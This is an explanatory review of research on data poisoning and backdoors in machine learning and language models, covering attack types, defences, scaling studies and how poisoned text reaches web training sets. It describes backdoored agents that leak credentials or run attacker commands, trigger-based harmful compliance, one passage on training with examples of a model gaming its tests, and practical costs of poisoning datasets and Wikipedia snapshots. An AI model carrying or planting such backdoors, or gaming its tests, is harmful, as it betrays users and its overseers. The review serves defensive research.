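# Unsolved problems in defending machine learning against data poisoning

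## What is data poisoning, and which of its problems do researchers call unsolved?

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or removing training data to change how a machine learning model behaves. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Its developers collect the examples (emails, photographs, web pages), and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit those examples. The developers then use the model on new inputs. An attacker who can get poisoned samples (examples the attacker wrote or altered) into the collection can therefore influence what the model does later, often without breaking into any of the developers' computers.

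The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). Few cases are documented outside research, because an attacker needs some control over training. In 2016, Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce offensive statements, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to try to make the scanning service VirusTotal misclassify it. All these systems kept learning from public input after release. A more recent campaign, Poison Fountain, asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to AI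 companies' data crawlers, according to Landymore (2026) in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*.

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons why modern neural networks are exposed. Their training sets are too large and varied for anyone to check every item, and the networks have enough capacity to memorise a few odd examples while still doing well on everything else. Language models also learn in several stages, each of which takes in data that an attacker might reach. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses mostly text from the web, and post-training then shapes the model with instructions, human preferences or tasks. Attackers can also corrupt the documents that a model retrieves at run time, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) showed that they can corrupt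 the memory an AI agent keeps between interactions. Neither is training data unless an AI company later scrapes it into a training set, which *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) warns could happen to corrupted web data.

### How a few examples steer a model

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a supplier whose promotional emails all land in a customer's spam folder. A competitor has flooded the customer with spam containing the supplier's name, and the customer's spam filter has learned to associate the name with spam.

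*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) tested attacks of this kind on SpamBayes, then a popular spam filter. SpamBayes gives every word a score from 0 (typical of legitimate mail) to 1 (typical of spam). Apart from a correction that matters mainly for rare words, the score is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate ones that do.

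Suppose a company trains the filter on 2,500 spam and 2,500 legitimate messages, and the supplier's name appears in 40 of the legitimate messages and in no spam, so the name scores 0. A competitor then sends 100 spam messages that mention the name, and the company includes them in the next round of training, correctly marked as spam. They make up only 2% of the training messages, but the name now appears in 100 of 2,600 spam messages (3.8%) and in 40 of 2,500 legitimate ones (1.6%), so its score rises to about 0.71.

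SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words in an email and files it as spam if the combined score exceeds 0.9, so a single word rarely decides the outcome. An attacker would therefore also use other words likely to occur in the supplier's mail, such as the names of its products and staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, adding 300 attack messages to a training set of 5,000. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

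They also tried a much blunter attack, in which each message contained tens of thousands of common words. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the filter misfiled 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure somewhat understates the attacker's share of the training text, because the attack messages were so long. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original emails together.

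### What attackers aim for

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks.

An indiscriminate attack tries to raise the model's error rate across ordinary inputs. The attack with tens of thousands of common words is of this type, since it would likely lead users to switch the filter off. NIST calls this type availability poisoning and observes that developers can usually detect it by monitoring standard performance metrics, because the damage is large. Developers who detect the attack this way are still left with a ruined model.

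A targeted attack changes the model's output only on inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as one supplier's bids. A developer who measures clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs that carry no attack, will see nothing wrong unless the test happens to include the target.

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a pattern or a topic. In 2017 Gu and colleagues trained a traffic sign classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a small yellow sticker on it. Because the same trigger works on almost any input, a backdoor can affect many more inputs than a targeted attack, but someone has to place the trigger on the input when the model is in use. The types can overlap. For example, a supplier's name in an email acts much like a trigger, although the supplier puts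 it there, not the attacker.

Any of these attacks may also be clean-label, meaning that the label on each poisoned sample looks correct. The sticker attack is not clean-label, because its training set contains images of stop signs labeled as speed limits, and a person checking the images could notice the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. NIST considers this realistic for malware detection, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus software labels it.

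In feature collision, one clean-label method, the attacker makes small changes to a picture of, say, a parrot until the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a particular picture of a dog. A person checking the data still sees a correctly labelled parrot, but training on it makes the network more likely to classify that dog picture as a parrot. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned samples than backdoors that use mislabelled samples.

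### Where a defender can act

Defences work before, during or after training. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) and both surveys from 2022 cover all three stages, and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) still divides the field this way. The stages at which a defender can act depend on the threat model, which is the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants.

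Data sanitisation means removing or rewriting suspicious data before training. It requires access to the data and sometimes a separate set that the developer already trusts. Nelson and colleagues proposed an early version for spam filters. They trained small filters with and without each new email, and rejected the email if adding it made the filter clearly worse on a validation set of 50 messages. Every attack message stuffed with common words reduced the number of correctly filed legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off separated the two without error. The method failed against the attack on one particular email. That attack affects how the filter handles an email that has not arrived yet, so a test on existing mail may not detect it.

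A developer can weaken the effect of poisoned samples by limiting how much any one example changes the model's parameters at each training step and adding some random noise to the change. This helps because poisoned samples often cause unusually large changes. The defense requires control of the training procedure, so a customer who pays another company to train the model can't use it.

After training, a defender can check the model for a backdoor, try to remove it, or screen inputs while the model is in use. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign all sorts of images to one class. In a model with a sticker backdoor, that change is small and looks like the sticker, while in a normal model it is scattered over most of the picture. Defenders can use these methods even on models that somebody else trained, but many, including Neural Cleanse,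 need the model's parameters and a small batch of clean data.

Ordinary security measures also help. Cinà and colleagues recommend restricting who may change training data and logging who does, so that a developer who discovers an attack can find and exclude its source.

### The open problems listed in 2020

Goldblum and colleagues ended their review of defences with a list of open problems, which they said reflected their own interests and was not exhaustive. Much of the list concerned how research conditions differed from practical use. Researchers had demonstrated attacks on text, speech, malware detection and recommendation systems, but had built and tested defences mainly for image classification. How well those defences would work in other applications was unknown. As late as 2025, NIST wrote that most backdoor defences addressed image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern.

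Another listed problem is the resources that defenses need. Some detectors learn to recognise a poisoned model by comparing many clean and poisoned models, which the defender has to train first. One such method needs thousands of them, according to NIST. Other detectors need clean data to compare against, and a developer who collects all their data from the web may have none.

The most fundamental problem on the list is poison that does not look anomalous. Most defences rely on finding irregularities in the data or the model's behaviour, and Goldblum and colleagues wrote that existing methods often fail when there are none. The attack on a single supplier's email is one example. Better engineering may not be enough to solve the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues, cited by NIST, showed that without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs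 naturally in the data. They could identify and remove the poisoned samples only by assuming that the backdoor was the strongest feature present. The problem remains open, and *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poison that survives defences applied to the data.

In 2019 Tan and Shokri got past several detectors by making the model's internal representations of poisoned samples resemble those of clean ones, but their method required controlling the training process. Researchers did not know whether an attacker who supplies only data could do the same.

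Defence against poisoning can also conflict with privacy. In federated learning, for example, many phones each train a model on their owner's data and send only the resulting updates to a central server. The server would have to inspect individual updates to find a malicious participant, but these can reveal information about users. Cryptographic methods that hide each update protect users' privacy but also prevent this inspection. Honest participants also differ a great deal from one another, so an unusual update may not be malicious.

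Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the trained model, which also limits the effect of a poisoned sample. However, it often lowers accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues also reported a very large gap between the protection guaranteed by theory and the protection seen in experiments. It was unclear whether the theory was too pessimistic or the experimental attacks were too weak.

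The same gap between theory and practice affects certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a given result. According to the survey, these defences were far from giving meaningful guarantees at realistic scale in 2020.

### What the 2022 surveys added

Cinà and colleagues directed much of their criticism at the attacks. Some published attacks assume that the attacker controls the entire training set, which hardly anyone does in practice. The 2020 survey had similarly complained that attackers in the literature seemed to know the whole dataset. It had also reported that many attacks worked less well than claimed once the victim used a different network or training method. Stopping one of these attacks may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works.

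According to the surveys, the most effective and stealthy attacks require too much computation to use on large networks. They choose poisoned samples by solving one optimisation problem inside another, since each candidate has to be judged by the model that would result from training on it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* called for methods that need less computation, so that researchers could assess the robustness of large models at all. At least one kind of backdoor was later shown not to need this optimisation. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted it in language models of up to 13 billion parameters using 250 documents.

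Cinà and colleagues called the sound evaluation of defences the most pressing problem. Without tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, a developer learns only that a defence stops attackers who don't know about it. For example, Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, but an attacker can make this much harder by adding some correctly labelled images that carry the trigger.

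*Wild Patterns Reloaded* gives an idea of how little the defences had been tested. It covered more than 70 defences but listed only four works with adaptive attacks, and those aimed at backdoor defences tended to break the same few. Only about one defence in six had been tested against more than one kind of trigger. Around fifty had been tested against fixed-patch triggers, such as the yellow sticker, and eleven against triggers that form a natural part of the scene. The survey found no defence that had been tested against optimised, clean-label indiscriminate attacks.

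## How many poisoned examples does an attacker need?

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining usually measured the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training set. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, let the attacker control 0.1% of it. If the share is fixed, an attacker needs more poisoned documents for larger models, because they are trained on more data. Chinchilla-optimal training, a rule of thumb from 2022, uses about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of the model's parameters, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. To control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. A model ten times larger would require ten times as many documents.

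If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are harder to poison than small ones because they train on more data. Large models are easier to poison if attackers need only a fixed number of documents, because developers collect text from more sources, which gives attackers more places to plant the same number of documents.

### Training 72 models from scratch

Souly and colleagues compared these two possibilities in the study that planted a backdoor with 250 documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, to vary the clean data while keeping the model size fixed. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups. They ran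 every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without any post-training. They had each model continue 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of the continuations, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

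The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them made up 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text but learned the backdoor about equally well.

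Testing only three numbers of poisoned documents cannot locate the threshold precisely. The results would look the same if the threshold were 120 documents for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. However, models of different sizes learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents, which makes a large difference in their thresholds less likely.

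Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs, depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Each poisoned sample was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples used for a single parameter update. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

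### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80% at every dataset size they tried.

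The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results in which the success rate is about (2/*n*)^(*b*^*k*), where *n* is the size of the dataset, *k* the number of poisoned samples and *b* roughly 0.9. As *k* grows, the exponent shrinks towards 0 and the success rate approaches 1. By this formula, reaching an 80% success rate on a dataset of 100,000 examples takes only about a sixth more poisoned samples than on a dataset of 1,000. Other formulas might also fit, and the researchers warn against relying on this one.

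The training settings affected the number of poisoned samples needed more than the clean data did. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The developer chooses the learning rate, so an attacker can't know the required number exactly.

### Other behaviours and contrary results

The number also depends on what the model has to learn. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent (a model that issues commands on a computer) to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs, the agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share did not predict success, but the amount of clean data varied only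 fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

*Phantom Transfer* reports a contrary result, in which doubling the number of poisoned examples did not strengthen the attack when their share of the training data stayed at 40%. To make the examples, the attacker instructs a model to love, say, Catholicism, has it write short answers to everyday questions, and deletes every answer that refers to Catholicism. Models trained on the remaining answers still tend to name Catholicism as a favourite. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

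This may be because the experiment used no trigger. Without one, the clean examples train the model to answer the same kind of question differently, which directly counteracts the poison. When an attack uses a trigger, the clean examples contain no evidence about what the model should do when the trigger appears. This can't be the whole explanation, because Rando and Tramèr used a trigger in 2023 when they poisoned the human preference data used to train a chatbot, and their backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

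Theory does not yet explain why a constant number of poisoned examples can be enough, either. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a very simple classifier to find how strong a trigger must be when the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. If the classifier works with fixed features of the input, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the required strength is proportional to only π^(−1/4), so an attacker who poisons a hundredth as much data needs a trigger about 3 times as strong instead of 10 times. This helps explain why poisoning a tiny fraction can work, but the fraction still matters. If the clean data grew twentyfold around the same poisoned examples, this attacker would need a trigger about twice as strong, whereas Souly and colleagues kept their trigger the same.

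Larger models may learn more from each example, which could offset some of the dilution of poisoned documents by clean text. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were poisoned. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour faster, but the Gemma 2 family showed the reverse, and the evidence on backdoors was only suggestive. Model size can't be the full explanation, because the attack worked similarly when Souly and colleagues changed the amount of clean text and kept the model the same.

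### When clean data strengthens the poison

In some cases adding clean data helps the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed the open model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to those traits. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy on these lists and asked it everyday questions, it never answered in German.

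The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. The copy trained on this mixture responded in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced a rate of at most 4.0%. When the researchers fixed the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share, the rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and was zero at both extremes.

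Clarke and colleagues suggest that the poisoned data is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and everyday questions don't involve it. Clean examples show the task without the German trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

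*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q*·*n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data with the same task. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is about 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added. Clean data doesn't affect the term *c*/*n*ₚ, so *L* could never exceed about 0.06 with 100 poisoned examples. In the actual experiment with 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones.

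The effect can occur without one copy of a model learning from another. Clarke and colleagues trained an image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that carried a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled digits of other classes. When digits from those other classes carried the patch, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. The figure rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4.

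They also used examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an instruction asking for that behaviour. Some developers add such instructions to keep bad behaviour from spreading to normal use. After training on only these examples, 6.7% of the model's answers under the instruction were misaligned, up from 4.3% before training. When only 20% of a dataset of the same size was poisoned, the figure was 15.7%.

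The effect requires clean data that resembles the poison. When general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The effect also weakened when the share of poison was very low, with fewer than one poisoned example per batch on average. Souly and colleagues poisoned a 13-billion-parameter model with 250 documents, or one per billion tokens, so the effect may not carry over to pretraining, which Clarke and colleagues did not test. Because of the effect, a developer who fine-tunes a test model on a suspicious dataset alone can wrongly conclude that the dataset is harmless.

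### Does the backdoor survive later training?

An attacker who poisons pretraining data also needs the backdoor to survive whatever training follows. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Pythia. How fast it weakened depended on how they had distributed the poison, and they could not explain the pattern. In the Llama experiments, they placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

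The researchers also trained backdoored models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the same kind of training almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the training concerned the same behaviour that the attacker had planted. They acknowledge that they did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training and that they studied only a narrow set of simple behaviours.

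Zhang and colleagues had run a more realistic test a year earlier. They pretrained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on example answers and on human preferences between answers. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of four planted behaviours persisted through the later training: writing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring a particular product or false claim. Compliance with harmful requests did not persist, although the trigger often made the models poisoned for that behaviour incoherent. The researchers thought the models might have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern.

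The gibberish backdoor persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. That is a million tokens, about 2.4 times as many as in the later study's 250 documents, so the two results are of the same order of magnitude. But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they could not separate the effect of the amount of poisoned text from the effect of its share of the training data.

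In a more recent study of agents, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which taught them to run an attacker's command. They then gave the models clean post-training, including reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. When the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the smallest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts, the middle one on 51.9% and the largest on 92.7%. A rare string of characters worked much less well as a trigger, reaching 10.5% in the largest model.

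This backdoor's success rate was low right after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the conversation format in which agents receive requests. The rate rose once fine-tuning taught them that format. A developer who tests only the pretrained model could therefore miss the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues also tested the rare-string trigger with far less poison. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. A run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, but each figure comes from a single run, so neither is precise. The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. A similar amount of text had a much weaker effect here, where the behaviour was more complex and had to survive post-training.

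### What a threat model should assume

A threat model for pretraining should specify how many documents the attacker can insert and their total length, and keep both fixed as the training set grows. For a simple backdoor, 250 documents is a reasonable starting assumption, but fewer might work if they were better designed. The failure with 100 documents doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only one design and one behaviour. For an agent that runs commands after full post-training, the evidence only suggests that reliable attacks need far more than 2,500 documents at the sizes tested. Applying any of these figures to models trained on trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

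Defenders should not rely on clean data to dilute a backdoor or on ordinary post-training to remove it. For attacks without a trigger and attacks on preference data, they should also record the share of examples that are poisoned, because it seems to matter more in those cases.

When an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, a filter has to let through fewer than that number. If 250 documents are enough and the filter catches 99% of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to place 25,000. Whether that stops an attacker depends on how easily outsiders can add text to the training data.

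## How does poison get into collected data, and which collection practices keep it out?

Outsiders can add text to a training set without contacting its developers, because most of the text comes from web pages that other people run. Much of it passes through Common Crawl, a public archive that copies part of the web about once a month. Among open collections of text for pretraining language models, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*).

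### From a web page to a training set

A cooking blog might post a recipe with a comment section underneath. The blog's owner decides who may comment, and can ask crawlers (programs that download pages automatically) to stay away. If Common Crawl's crawler visits, it stores the page's source code as the server sends it, without running the page's scripts, so the archive lacks anything a browser would load afterwards.

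The developers of the training set control the remaining steps. They extract the text from each page's source code and discard menus and other navigation. Then they remove pages in the wrong language, pages with unusual features such as many symbols or heavy repetition, and near-duplicates. DCLM's developers also use a classifier trained to recognise good text, while C4, an older collection, relies on simple rules such as dropping lines that don't end in a punctuation mark.

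An attacker controls some text on a page but none of these steps. However, the developers of open collections publish their filters, so an attacker can test a text against them in advance. Developers designed these filters to improve data quality, not to detect poison.

### Content that changes after a dataset lists its address

Most research on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether this was possible in practice and found two ways to do it.

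Maintainers of image datasets often can't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. They publish a list of web addresses instead, with a caption or a name for each image, and everyone who wants to train on the dataset downloads the images, sometimes years later. If the owner of a listed domain has let it expire, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

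In each of the ten datasets studied, an attacker could have gained control of at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year at July 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. New datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M's maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000.

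To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested how poisoning affects a model, using their own copy of LAION-400M. For each target picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained an image classifier on the altered data. The classifier gave six of ten target pictures the label the researchers had chosen. In a second test, a safety filter built on the same kind of model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. The attacker in these tests could not change the captions, so keeping captions fixed does not prevent this kind of poisoning.

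Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the method. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found only one, where a domain reseller was showing advertisements.

### Why hashes reject harmless changes

The proposed fix is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The maintainer publishes each image's hash along with its address. The download program recomputes the hash and discards any image whose hash does not match. This prevents split-view poisoning if the maintainer recorded the hash before the attack, but it does not catch images that were already poisoned when the maintainer first collected them.

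Hash checks also reject images that websites have changed for ordinary reasons. Resizing, cropping or re-encoding a photograph produces a new file with a new hash, even if no person could see the difference. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of Conceptual Captions 3M with what was online in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the available images.

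Checking images against perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep most images with harmless changes. The COYO-700M dataset includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original, so these hashes offer little protection against a deliberate attack.

Six of the datasets had adopted cryptographic hashes by the 2024 version of the paper: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Three datasets that came out after the paper first appeared (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

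Users do not always check the hashes that datasets publish. LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. It is unknown how many users check the hashes of the six datasets that added them more recently.

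### Edits timed to precede a snapshot

The second weakness is in sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia forbids crawling its live pages and publishes snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but they can't correct a snapshot afterwards. If a malicious edit is online when the software copies the article, it stays in that snapshot and in every training set built from it.

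The software copied articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 they examined were easier to poison than English.

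Nobody could edit so many articles in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive addresses. But an attacker who needs only 250 documents would have to make about 3,800 edits at a success rate of 6.5%, or fewer if they tried the same articles again.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so a malicious edit would be online for about a tenth of the 24 hours, and 89.5% of articles would be safe from a single edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. This would catch 90% of bad edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay.

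The benefit of random order is hard to judge from these figures because the two estimates are not comparable. The 10.5% of articles that random order would leave exposed is calculated from an average, while the 6.5% estimated for the existing procedure is a deliberately cautious lower bound. The case for a delay is clearer because both of its figures come from the same records.

Neither remedy stops an attacker who repeats the edit from other accounts, chooses articles that few people watch, or makes changes that look correct to a moderator. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikimedia changed its snapshots.

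All these fixes need either a trusted original to compare against or a moderator who can spot bad edits, and Common Crawl has neither. The researchers suggested that developers trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, but left this to future work.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf and colleagues therefore looked at the rest of the web, where an outsider can often add text through a comment section. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that text planted on a page ends up in a training set:

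P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable).

The first factor is the share of pages where outsiders can post. The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4% of them.

The second is the chance that a comment survives text extraction. To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues replaced comments in archived pages with their own questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the extraction software that Dolma 3's developers use, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

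The third factor is the chance that a poisoned page passes Dolma 3's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all three. Deduplication removed nothing further. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

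Multiplying the three factors gives 0.13%. Graf and colleagues point out that this is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but an attacker would reach it only by posting on every page with a comment section. A smaller attack that placed 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts if the attacker chose pages at random, and most would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who tried only pages with a comment section would succeed about 4% of the time and need roughly 6,300 comments.

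Several things could raise that number. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% accepted posts without an account. The simulation also left out spam filters, moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives, and the chance that the crawler never returns to the page.

Comments are also much shorter than the documents in the 250-document study, which averaged 1,680 tokens each. A comment of 37.5 words has about 50. If the total amount of poisoned text matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would have to post more than 200,000 comments for about 8,400 to survive. The study's documents also consisted largely of random tokens, which may pass quality filters less often than fluent questions and answers.

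Advertisers can also place content on pages they don't own, but Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in more than a million advertising slots in the archive. Common Crawl stores a page before scripts load most of its advertisements. Even when the researchers ran the scripts on 10,000 pages, they extracted no text that an advertiser had written. They also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the comments' survival.

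Some developers have a language model rephrase web text before training to improve its quality, and this is a more promising defence against some kinds of poison. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, random characters survived rephrasing in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger attached to harmful answers survived in 6.7%. A false claim that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

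### Do planted comments change a model?

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that contained such claims, for example that Citroen is better than Renault. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

With 0.001% poison, the largest model preferred the attacker's brand in 63.7% of cases, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning on clean data narrowed the gap to 2.3 percentage points (53.6% against 51.3%). Using a hundred times as much poison raised the rate after tuning only to 54.0%. When the researchers wrote the claims as plain text, without labels marking question and answer, the effect on the largest model disappeared after tuning.

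For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, 0.001% of the training data is about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments. The researchers added this text directly to the data, without passing it through the crawl and the filters. So they showed separately that comments can reach a training set and that such text can change a model, but they did not show that comments on real websites have changed one.

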